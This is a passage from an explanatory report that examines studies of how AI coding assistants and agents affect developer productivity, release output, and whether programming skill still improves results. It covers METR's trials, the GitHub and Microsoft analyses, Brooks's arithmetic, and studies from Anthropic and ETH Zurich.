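If she is unwilling to do the last three by hand and submits only the other seven, the trial will measure a saving of 5 percent instead of 27.5 percent. Suppose four developers behave like her, and a fifth, who would save 60 percent on every task, refuses to join. The true saving for all five is 34 percent, but the trial still measures 5 percent. More tasks of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. The real bias was probably smaller, since many of METR's developers withheld no tasks.

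Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers tend to give up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI comes out too short, which makes the measured time saving too small. Agents also made time harder to record. A developer who starts an agent and works on something else for an hour might report five minutes for the task or sixty-five.

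*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), tries to estimate the size of the bias from METR's published data. It found an overall time saving of about 6 percent, with 12 percent on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5 percent on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the estimate to 20 percent. TFD calls this a rough exercise and notes that nobody can truly correct for data that was never collected. The 20 percent estimate may still be too low, because cutting a task from 20 hours to two is a far larger saving than the best results in the trial.

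METR is considering several new study designs, each with drawbacks. If METR set the tasks, developers couldn't hold any back, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would also prevent developers from holding tasks back. But those assigned to work without AI would have to give it up completely, so even more developers would probably refuse to take part.

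### Measurements since the second trial

Because it has become hard to take AI away from developers, researchers now study records of those who choose to use it. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. Microsoft offered its engineers GitHub's agent, Copilot CLI, and also gave certain divisions and individuals access to Claude Code. The researchers estimated that engineers who adopted either agent merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted through all four months. Most had already had Copilot in their code editors for years, so this gain was in addition to any from the older tools.

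However, nobody assigned these agents at random. Engineers who already produced more pull requests were more likely to try Copilot CLI, as were those whose colleagues used it. A study can adjust for these differences, but an engineer who starts using an agent at the beginning of a busy project may look more productive because of the project, not the agent. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

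METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026 to estimate how much time the agent saved them. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. METR compared this with the time the person actually spent, counting each ten-minute period in which they typed a message. By this measure, the seven people worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with the agent. The person with the largest speedup ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR's first trial would have missed some of the benefit of running agents in parallel because it timed tasks one by one.

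METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit. People use agents mostly on tasks where they expect them to work, and not for the rest of the day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done that day. People also use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. When METR examined eight pull requests from one staff member, such work made up nearly half of the time they were estimated to take without AI.

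Epoch AI's Codex study applied a similar method to 41 core contributors. The share of days with work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI rose from 2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 8 percent a year later. This suggests that the gains are growing, though neither method can measure how large they are.

Technical workers also report that AI has increased their speed more than the value of their work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. For instance, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but doesn't matter much to the project.

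Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew that developers had misjudged the effect of AI in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people answered tenfold or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

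### Why the results disagree

The next table converts each main result into a change in time per task. For the two studies that counted pull requests, the conversion assumes that people worked the same hours and that the average pull request stayed the same size.

| Study | Tools | Reported result | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022 | 55.8% less time | −56% |
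| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022–23 | 26% more pull requests | −21% |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's own AI features, 2024 | 21% less time | −21% |
| Becker and colleagues | Mainly Cursor, early 2025 | 19% more time | +19% |
| METR, returning developers | Late-2025 tools, including agents | 18% less time | −18% |
| METR, new developers | Late-2025 tools, including agents | 4% less time | −4% |
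| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Command-line agents, 2026 | 24% more pull requests | −19% |

Four of the seven results are close to a saving of one fifth, but that doesn't mean AI saves developers a fifth of their time. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since several of the estimates are very imprecise. The 2026 figure also measures time saved on top of what older tools already saved, whereas the 2022–23 figure compares Copilot with no Copilot. The studies used different people and different work, so the table doesn't show that agents are no better than autocomplete.

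Many other studies can't be converted. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it. A typical paper used about five. "Task completion time" could mean measured minutes, a percentage that developers guessed, or how strongly they agreed with a statement. Wittig and colleagues concluded that such results can usually show whether AI helped, but not how much.

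In the papers that set out to study productivity, 71 percent of the results based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 54.5 percent of those based on objective measures. Some of the gap may come from how the survey questions are worded. If a developer disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool", researchers can't tell whether the tool made no difference or did harm. The comparison doesn't prove that developers overrate AI, since the two sets of results often come from different studies of different things. But it fits METR's first trial, which used both kinds of measure with the same developers.

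Many developers at the bank BNY were satisfied with GitHub Copilot even though they said it saved them little time. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,989 survey responses from the bank. Of those who answered, 86 percent were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, yet about 60 percent said it saved them less than an hour a week, or under 2.5 percent of a 40-hour week. The correlation between satisfaction and time saved was only 0.34, so one accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in the other. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied despite reporting savings of no more than half an hour a week.

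The time savings were the developers' own guesses, so the survey can't show how much time Copilot really saved. In interviews with 11 of the bank's developers, some said they no longer had to interrupt colleagues or search websites for help, and one compared Copilot to a co-worker. Some developers in METR's first trial also said that working with AI took less effort. A tool that makes work more pleasant may also make it feel quicker, which could explain part of the gap between felt and measured speed.

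### Speed and skill

Time savings alone don't show that programming skill matters less. Suppose a task takes an expert one hour and a novice two. If AI halves both times, the expert is still twice as fast. If it saves the expert 10 percent and the novice 50 percent, they take 54 and 60 minutes, and most of the expert's speed advantage is gone. To learn which is happening, researchers have to compare time savings among people with different levels of skill.

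The early experiments suggest that AI tools narrow the gap between less and more experienced developers, since Cui and colleagues found larger gains among the less experienced. But they measured experience by a developer's rank or time at Microsoft, and a recent recruit may have programmed for twenty years. Across the studies that Wittig and colleagues reviewed, junior developers generally gained more, while results for senior developers were mixed. Nearly everyone in these experiments was a working programmer, so the results can't show how a clinic manager who has never programmed would do with the same agent.

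In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down most on the issues they knew best. This suggests that in early 2025, an expert's knowledge of a project still helped more than the tools did. Agents have improved a lot since then, but the second trial doesn't show whether this is still true, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were the most likely to be missing from it.

Most of these studies also stop when the task is finished, so they don't test what the developer has understood. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. All the students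 then had to add features without the agent. The agent users did only slightly better than the others at this, and they did worse after the researchers adjusted for the better programs the agent users had started from.

The students who had scored higher on a web programming quiz beforehand understood their programs better, whichever tool they used. But among agent users, a high score made no clear difference to how well the first version worked, so researchers who measured only the finished task would have concluded that skill no longer mattered.

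## Why more code has not produced as much more software

A developer who writes code twice as fast does not necessarily finish twice as much software, because the rest of the job may take as long as before. The computer scientist Fred Brooks used this reasoning in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) to argue that no single development in technology or management promised a tenfold gain in productivity within a decade.

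### Brooks's arithmetic

Brooks distinguished the essential difficulties of making software from the accidental ones. The essential difficulties are working out what the program's data are, how they relate, and what must happen in each case. The accidental ones are expressing this in a programming language and making it run on a particular machine. "Accidental" is a term from Aristotle and means only that the difficulty is not inherent in software. In the bookkeeping example, deciding when an invoice counts as overdue is essential, while remembering how Python compares two dates is accidental.

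Most observers at the time credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Those languages removed accidental work, of which there is a limited amount. Eliminating all of it would make a programmer ten times as productive if it takes nine tenths of the effort, but only twice as productive if it takes half. Brooks had no measurement of the share, but he believed conceptual work already took most of the time.

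He also gave reasons why the essential work would stay hard. Large programs contain few repeated parts, so their complexity grows faster than their size. Software has to fit institutions and other systems whose rules are often arbitrary and keep changing. Clients usually can't say exactly what they want until they have tried a version of the program.

Brooks expected little from AI, because the hard thing about building software was "deciding what to say, not saying it". A few programs could already generate code from a statement of the problem, but only for narrow tasks such as sorting, and he found it hard to imagine how anyone could extend this to ordinary software. Language models have now done so. His arithmetic still holds, but his conclusion is now weaker, because he counted designing a program and testing its concepts as essential work, and agents help with both.

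The same arithmetic works for any share of time. Suppose developers spend a share *s* of their time coding, and a tool makes coding *k* times as fast. Work that used to take an hour now takes (1 − s) + s/k hours, so in the same working time they can finish this many times as much:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If programmers spend half their time on code and a tool makes only coding twice as fast, they finish 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or 1.33, times as much work in the same time. As coding gets faster, this figure approaches but can't exceed 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of their time that coding originally took.

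| Share of time spent coding | Output if coding is twice as fast | Output if coding is ten times as fast | Output if coding is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.05 times | 1.09 times | 1.10 times |
| 61% | 1.44 times | 2.22 times | 2.56 times |
| 90% | 1.82 times | 5.26 times | 10 times |

The last row is Brooks's condition for a tenfold gain. The other two use the lowest and highest shares that researchers have reported.

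### How much of the week is coding

*Today was a Good Day*, the 2019 paper by Meyer, Barr and colleagues that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, gives the range of 9 to 61 percent. It also reports 5,971 survey responses from developers at Microsoft. If coding takes 9 to 61 percent of developers' time, reducing that time to zero would let them finish only 1.1 to 2.6 times as much.

Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers count as coding. According to *Knowledge Activation* (2026), coding takes up 11 to 16 percent of working time in surveys with detailed lists of activities. The share rises above 60 percent when coding is defined to include debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

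In mid-2024, Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked 484 Microsoft developers how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities in the past week (*Time Warp*, 2025). Coding took about 11 percent of the time, meetings and other communication 12 percent, debugging 9 percent, designing systems 6 percent and code review 5 percent. The developers wanted to spend 20 percent of their time coding. Only 8 percent of those invited replied, and Microsoft was running a security campaign that may have disrupted the usual week. But Amazon Web Services gave a similar figure, about one hour of coding a day, according to Lake (2024) in *Amazon says developers spend ‘just one hour per day’ on actual coding*.

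As with Loukides's estimate, the maximum gain is larger if agents do more than write code. If an agent did only the coding, instantly, the developers in the survey by Kumar and colleagues would finish 1.12 times as much. If it also did all the debugging and code review, which together with coding take 25 percent of their week, they would finish 1.33 times as much. The time surveys count as coding doesn't exactly match what Brooks calls accidental work. Surveys leave out setting up a development environment, which is accidental work, and they include essential work, such as noticing the "disputed" field while writing the invoice code.

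More code can also mean more reviewing, so the other work may take longer. Developers may instead spend less time on it. Vella (2026), in *The Middle Loop*, a talk about her master's research at the University of Auckland, reports that engineers who used AI spent less time writing code but did not put the time they saved into design. They felt they were spending less time on almost all of the six tasks she asked about, including design.

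### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the gain from AI in writing code carries over to published releases. They studied more than 100,000 developers, using public GitHub activity from 2022 to early 2026 and Microsoft's confidential records of who used GitHub Copilot.

Developers tend to try new tools when they are busy, so the researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who never did, had been about as active, and had opened a pull request at the same time one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-users may have been using AI privately by 2025. They then compared the two groups week by week before and after the adoption date, a method called a matched event study. Their main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimentation was over.

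As a check, they applied the method to two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro led to a burst of activity that soon faded. After developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, their commits stayed about 23 percent higher. With agents that work beside the developer, commits stayed 109 percent higher, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the gain.

| Measure | Autocomplete alone | Agents beside the developer alone | All three generations, cumulative |
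|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

Agents that work beside the developer raised lines of code eightfold and releases by 20 percent. All the tools together raised lines of code about seventeenfold and releases by 30 percent. People sometimes mix these figures, as Narayanan and Kapoor do when they compare the eightfold increase in lines of code with the 30 percent increase in releases.

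The cumulative column adds up separate estimates for the three generations. Agents that work alone account for 34 percentage points of the rise in commits but have no release figure, because they can't publish a release. Without them, commits still rise by about 145 percent, nearly five times the rise in releases.

The drop from lines of code to commits is weak evidence of a bottleneck, since agents often write wordier code than people do. The drop from commits and pull requests to releases is more informative, but the figures cover somewhat different groups of developers. Demirer and colleagues averaged each developer's percentage change in commits. Agents working alongside the developer raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active. The release figures exclude most of the sample, because most developers had published nothing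 in the weeks before adoption. The researchers still report that, at every level of earlier activity, the gains shrink as work gets closer to release.

The effect on releases also varied by tool. Claude Code users published 29 percent more releases, while the estimates for Copilot's agent and Codex were close to zero. This may reflect differences among the people who chose each tool. Releases also vary in size, so counting them can understate improvements. A team that publishes monthly could put twice as many features into each version without publishing more often.

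These data cover only public projects. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar pattern inside companies. The study compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using 300 million work records from 718 firms, including code changes, tasks and calendar events. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but software output did not rise to match. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

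CircleCI, a company that runs automated systems for building and testing new code, found a similar pattern in its analysis of 28 million runs of these systems, according to an article from the publisher O'Reilly. Activity rose by 59 percent, but the median team sent 7 percent less work through its main branch, the version of the code from which teams usually release. Only 70.8 percent of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. The 59 percent seems to cover all teams together, so a few very active teams may account for part of the contrast.

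### More apps but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four online stores, though a release doesn't show that anyone uses the app. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. Monthly releases on Google Play recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000, after a long decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

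The researchers had usage figures for the first three stores (ratings for Apple, downloads for the others). Total use of each month's new apps in their first three months stayed flat or fell. Brooks had pointed out that when *n* people use copies of a program, its developers are in effect *n* times as productive, and by that standard an app that nobody installs adds nothing.

The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues argue that this rules out people finding apps that suited them better, but it does not. If monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, the number of such apps would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some people might therefore have found a better app even though total use did not grow.

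The new apps may be worse, or there may be too many for people to notice them all, and the data can't show which. The data also cover barely a year of apps built with agents, and ratings and downloads are rough measures of an app's value to its users. The study leaves out software that companies buy or build for their own use, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect more room for growth. They argue that consumer apps compete for a fairly fixed amount of attention, while companies still have many manual processes that software could take over. People also use agents to make small tools for themselves, which never appear in an app store.

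### Why unlimited code would have a limited effect

Suppose the developers at the bookkeeping company write eight changes a week and have time to review ten. With agents, they write 24. If every change needs a review, the company can merge only ten a week, 25 percent more than before, and the review queue grows by 14 changes a week. Economists call a stage like review a weak link because it limits the output of the whole process, however productive the other stages become.

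Demirer and colleagues use a less strict model, in which a plentiful input, such as code, can make up for some of the shortage of a scarce one, such as reviewers' time. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily it can do so. An elasticity of zero means the inputs have to come in fixed proportions, as in the example above, while at one or more, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

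The effect on output also depends on the weight of each input, meaning how much output responds to a small increase in it. With an elasticity of 0.25, multiplying the AI input by *A* while human effort stays the same multiplies the output of that stage by

(w/A³ + 1 − w)^(−1/3)

where *w* is the weight of the AI input. Suppose the AI and human inputs have equal weights, so that *w* is 0.5. Doubling the AI input gives (0.0625 + 0.5)^(−1/3), which is 1.21, so output rises by 21 percent. The equal weights are an assumption that keeps the example simple. The weight that best fitted the GitHub data was 0.75, and it gives larger gains.

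| AI input | Rise in output with equal weights | Rise in output with a weight of 0.75 on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 21% | 43% |
| Ten times as large | 26% | 59% |
| Unlimited | 26% | 59% |

The ceiling also depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights, unlimited AI input could raise output by 26 percent at an elasticity of 0.25, by 100 percent at 0.5 and by 700 percent at 0.75.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity and the weight from the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code. Starting from 228 percent more lines and applying the formula once for each later stage gives rises of 54 percent for files (51 measured), 30 for commits (36), 19 for pull requests (11), 13 for projects (14) and 9 for releases (10). The fit is good, but the researchers chose two numbers to match five results, and they call the model highly stylised.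 In the model with these two numbers, even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10 percent.

This calculation assumes that people put no extra effort into the later stages. The speed-up formula assumes the opposite, that developers can use every hour they save wherever the work needs it. Most teams are probably somewhere in between, because a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it but can't easily do the company lawyer's work.

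### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering. Deciding covers framing the problem, specifying what the software must do, and planning. Executing covers design and implementation, and delivering covers testing, verification, integration and maintenance. People often switch between these kinds of work rather than doing them in a fixed order. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has compressed executing but left deciding and delivering largely unchanged. They attribute the slow growth in releases to the human work of deciding and delivering, and cite Brooks on why deciding takes so much effort.

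The GitHub figures can be used to test only part of this explanation. They record code, proposals and releases, but not the time people spend deciding what to build. They also can't show why work stops. A pull request might go unmerged because nobody has had time to review it, because it is faulty, or because the team has decided that customers don't need the feature.

Making code easier to write can also add to the workload of the people who make decisions and review code. Anthropic's staff estimated in late 2025 that 27 percent of the work they did with AI would not otherwise have happened. According to O'Reilly's article, some of that work was valuable, such as prototypes that informed real decisions, while some had been too unimportant to do before. Either way, someone may have to review, test and maintain the result.

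### What holds up the later stages

One explanation is that people can review only so much code. The longer reviews that Chen and Stratton found fit this explanation, but the rise in revisions suggests that the code itself was part of the problem. If agents wrote code that needed fewer corrections, the same reviewers could approve more of it.

Organisations may also be slow to change how they work. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer blames workflows designed before AI and suggests smaller teams, with more people working on the final stages. Releases rose gradually after developers adopted agents, which offers some support for this explanation, though turning code into a release also takes time. But corporate procedure can't be the whole explanation, because many public GitHub projects presumably have no legal department or approval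 committee.

The tools had also not reached the last stages. Autocomplete raised pull requests by only 11 percent, while agents beside the developer raised them by 65 percent. Agents that work alone added another 72 percentage points to pull requests, twice what they added to commits, because they open pull requests themselves. Demirer and colleagues used the autocomplete results to predict the effects of agents beside the developer, but their predictions for files, commits and pull requests were too low by roughly two thirds. These agents help directly with the middle stages, so earlier bottlenecks do not limit all of their gains. The gain in commits among early Claude Code users also rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model in November 2025.

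This is good evidence that the limits of the tools in 2025 caused part of the bottleneck. Agents have since taken on more reviewing, but better tools had not removed every delay by mid-2026, even at a leading AI company. According to O'Reilly's article, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said in June that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team any more, and that verification, code review and security had become the bottlenecks.

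A company could test these explanations by letting agents approve low-risk changes while keeping its release schedule and staff the same. If it then delivered more features without more faults, the constraint would have been the requirement for human approval, not the difficulty of judging the code. If approved changes piled up before release, the release schedule would be the more likely constraint.

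The remaining human work doesn't always require a programmer. A release may be waiting for a security expert to read risky code or for a manager to choose a launch date, and knowing how to program would shorten only the first delay.

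## Whether knowing how to program still improves the result

A manager who can program might get better software from a coding agent than one who can't. People who see code only as a means to a goal tend to expect that understanding the problem will matter more than knowing how to program. To find out, researchers could give the same agent and the same tasks to four groups: people who understand the problem, people who can program, people who can do both, and people who can do neither. Judges would then rate the software without knowing who had made it. Each of the main studies covers only part of this design, and their results seem to conflict.

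### Three kinds of knowledge

Domain expertise is knowledge of the problem. A bookkeeper knows that a client who disputes an invoice shouldn't get a reminder about it. Programming skill is the ability to design a program and find out why it doesn't work. A programmer is more likely to ask what happens to an invoice with no due date. Familiarity with AI tools means knowing how agents behave, which helps a user decide when to ask for a plan before any code and how far to trust an agent that reports success.

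Knowledge of a particular codebase could count as either domain expertise or programming skill, though a non-programmer would probably call it programming. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs reward expertise*, argues that the most important skill in prompting is expertise in the subject of the prompt. His main example is a conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and ChatGPT about a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Tao wrote short messages, objected when an answer looked too complicated, and almost never took the model's advice about where to go next. Goedecke writes that he couldn't have got as far himself, even with unlimited use of the model. In his own job at GitHub, though, he relies on knowing the company's code, which lets him ask questions such as "but don't we already do X?"

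### Expertise in Claude Code sessions

The largest study is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. It leaves out non-interactive use, such as scripts that call the agent automatically.

The researchers had a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and rate the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, rather than testing the users directly. The model considered how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the month-end case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about the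 programming language Rust counts as a beginner.

The model also judged whether the user had achieved their goal. A success counted as "verified" if the transcript contained solid evidence of it, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
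| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

These rates compare sessions from the same month with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, and they account for whether the user had a software job. Most of the difference is between novices and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the task seems to bring most of the benefit. "Trouble" means errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Experts ran into it less often, and when they did, the work was worth about twice as much, so their troubled sessions aren't quite comparable with novices'.

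Anthropic also had the model list the decisions in each session. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, which approach to take and what counts as finished, but about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which language to use. Claude typically took 12 actions and produced 3,200 words for each message from an expert, compared with five actions and 600 words for each message from a novice. Much of that gap arose because experts and novices did different kinds of work. Among similar sessions, each step up the expertise scale came with 9 percent more actions and 13 percent more text, or about 41 and 63 percent more from the bottom of the scale to the top.

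To compare occupations, the model inferred each user's job from clues such as file names and vocabulary, which was possible in about 70 percent of sessions. The model was instructed not to treat coding itself as a sign of a software job. In sessions that changed any code, software workers reached verified success 34 percent of the time and people in other occupations 29 percent. The rates of at least partial success were 89 and 88 percent. Managers reached verified success slightly more often than software workers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at delegating, or may be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

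### What the ratings measure

Anthropic concludes that the ability to steer Claude comes more from knowing a domain well than from knowing how to write code. The data are good evidence that knowing something about the task helps, but much weaker evidence that programming skill doesn't.

One reason is that the expertise rating mixes domain expertise with programming skill. The accountant's high rating reflects domain expertise, but the engineer's low rating for Rust reflects a gap in programming knowledge, and the user in Anthropic's example of an expert session has deep knowledge of a codebase. In 56 percent of all sessions, the main activity was writing, fixing or testing code, or managing other agents, and software workers were the largest occupational group. A high rating must therefore often have meant that the user was good at programming.

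Occupation is also a poor measure of programming skill, because a biologist may have written analysis scripts for fifteen years. People who take up a coding agent are probably more comfortable with software than most of their colleagues, so the small gap between occupations can't show how someone who has never programmed would do.

One model rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. When a session goes smoothly, Claude has little reason to correct the user, which makes the user look more expert. Precise directions also raise the expertise rating, so part of the finding may be that precise directions work better, whatever else the user knows. Anthropic checked the ratings against automatic records, such as whether any code changed, and against the ratings of a stronger model, which agreed in most sessions. But sessions can be too long and complex for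 people to label reliably, and nobody tracked what happened to the code after the session ended.

Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it benefits from a finding that people in any profession can use it. This is a reason to want independent confirmation, but not to reject the finding.

### Building apps without seeing the code

In a study at ETH Zurich, *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) directly tested the knowledge of 100 students from universities in the city. Each student took a short test of general reasoning and a 12-question test of programming concepts, which used a notation that isn't from any real programming language. They also wrote an essay explaining a technical concept to a reader new to the subject.

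The students then built three small web apps by typing instructions to Claude Sonnet 4 in an environment that hid all the code. They explored a working sample app instead of reading a description of what to build, and had to describe its behaviour in their own words. In one task they reproduced an app, and in another they added features to one. The researchers gave the third app labels that didn't hint at its purpose, so that the model couldn't fill in the gaps by drawing on similar apps. A researcher graded each feature without knowing who had built it.

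| Measure | Correlation with app score | After allowing for general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming test | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| General reasoning test | 0.35 | – |
| Essay | 0.29 | 0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| How often the student used language models | −0.26 | – |

The average app score was 45 out of 100. A student who answered three more of the twelve programming questions correctly tended to score about 8 points higher on the app. This advantage is useful but not decisive, since programming test results account for only about 15 percent of the variation in app scores.

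Nobody could see the code, so the better programmers' advantage can't have come from reading or repairing it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science courses may teach people to break a problem into parts, or give them words for describing what a program does. A grader who saw only the instructions gave marks that correlated 0.48 with the app scores, so much of the difference probably came from how students described what they wanted. The researchers expect programming knowledge to matter more when people can also see and edit the code.

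However, the study measured what students already knew instead of teaching some of them to program, so it can't show that programming knowledge caused the better apps. Careful students might do well at both programming and making apps. The reasoning test was meant to rule out some explanations of this kind, but it had only 16 questions and wasn't very consistent, so it can't have ruled them all out. Every participant had also passed an introductory computer science course, so the study compared weaker and stronger programmers rather than programmers and non-programmers.

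The study is only weak evidence that programming knowledge matters more than familiarity with AI. It measured familiarity with one survey question about how often students used language models, and every student had used them for programming before. Frequent users also wrote weaker essays. They might have come to depend on AI for their writing, or weaker writers might have turned to AI more often.

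### Experienced developers and Cursor's agent

Experience seems to help professional developers work with agents. Suproteem Sarkar, of the University of Chicago, studied 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations that used Cursor. According to a newsletter account of the study, Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, developers with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code 6 percent more often. The pattern held after Sarkar adjusted for role, sector and seniority.

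With autocomplete, by contrast, less experienced developers accepted more suggestions, and Cui and colleagues found that they also gained more from it. A plausible reason for the difference is that autocomplete helps once a person has started writing, whereas an agent needs a description of the whole task. More experienced developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask the agent for a plan before any code, and developers who planned first accepted more of the result. Sarkar, quoted in LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), says work may be shifting from typing code to "the semantic activity of instructing and evaluating agents."

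Weekly merges also rose 39 percent after the agent became the default, in a comparison of 24 organisations with access to it and eight without. Sarkar found no significant increase in the share of code that teams later withdrew. But the comparison was between organisations, so it can't show whose skill produced the gain.

Acceptance is also an ambiguous measure of skill. Designers accepted the agent's code 14 percent more often than engineers did, but they may have asked for simpler things or missed faults that an engineer would have caught. The same doubts apply to the higher acceptance rate among experienced developers, though missed faults seem a less likely explanation in their case.

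Years of work also teach people about their company, its customers and how to delegate. Feng and Yun (2026) found that experienced developers kept control of AI tools by delegating in detail, while novices struggled between relying on them too much and cautiously avoiding them. Delegating in detail probably draws on all of this knowledge, and neither study can show how much it depends on programming skill.

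*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), which reports a small industrial trial, concludes that experience with AI matters at least as much as experience in robotics. Over two days of testing, robotics developers completed 4 of 21 tasks with an agent and 14 of 21 without AI. On the second day they completed only one task with the agent, and the developer who completed it had the most experience with AI. One completed task is weak evidence for that conclusion. The trial is better evidence that skilled people can't always make up for an agent that is bad at the work.

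*Vibe coding: programming through conversation with artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study of videos people made of their own vibe coding, called expertise in both programming and AI essential. It also noted that researchers had yet to find out what non-experts do, so its conclusion may not extend to them.

### Who describes the task

The Zurich results seem to contradict the tic-tac-toe experiment by Balepur and colleagues, in which students who knew more about web programming did not build better games with the agent. An important difference is that Balepur and colleagues gave students the rules of the game and the page's requirements in writing, so students could paste the list into the agent, and some relied on doing so. Nearly all the agent users scored highly, which left little room for skill to raise their scores. Students who had to write the code themselves, with a chatbot for help,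 did better if they knew more.

In the Zurich study, writing the requirements was most of the work. Thorgeirsson and colleagues withheld a written description because they expected students to copy it. So programming knowledge may improve the first version of a program mainly when the user has to work out what to ask for. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also used different models and tests of knowledge. Researchers could test it by repeating the Zurich study and giving half the students a full written description.

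An older study, of people who had never programmed, suggests that how much the user describes also matters. In *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future*, Feldman and Anderson (2024) recruited 67 undergraduates in late 2023 and gave each four small problems from introductory programming courses. The students saw example inputs and correct outputs, and described in English what the program should do. Codex, an early OpenAI model that predates the agent of the same name, then wrote the program, and a website tested it. Students could retry as often as they liked, but the model kept no record of earlier attempts.

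The non-programmers solved an average of 1.4 of the four problems. In an earlier study with the same method, students who had taken one programming course solved 2.6 of four. Because a description can succeed by luck, Feldman and Anderson also ran each one 20 times through another model. Non-programmers' descriptions produced a correct program 9 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for those by students who had taken a course. One non-programmer submitted 90 descriptions and solved two problems.

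Many of the non-programmers had trouble with wording. They didn't know, for instance, that "group" and "set" can mean different things in programming. But on one problem, which was to count the "&" symbols in a list, they did better than the students who had taken a programming course. Their descriptions worked 94 percent of the time, against 58 percent for the other group. Ordinary English was enough to state the task completely, and most of the non-programmers simply asked for the count.

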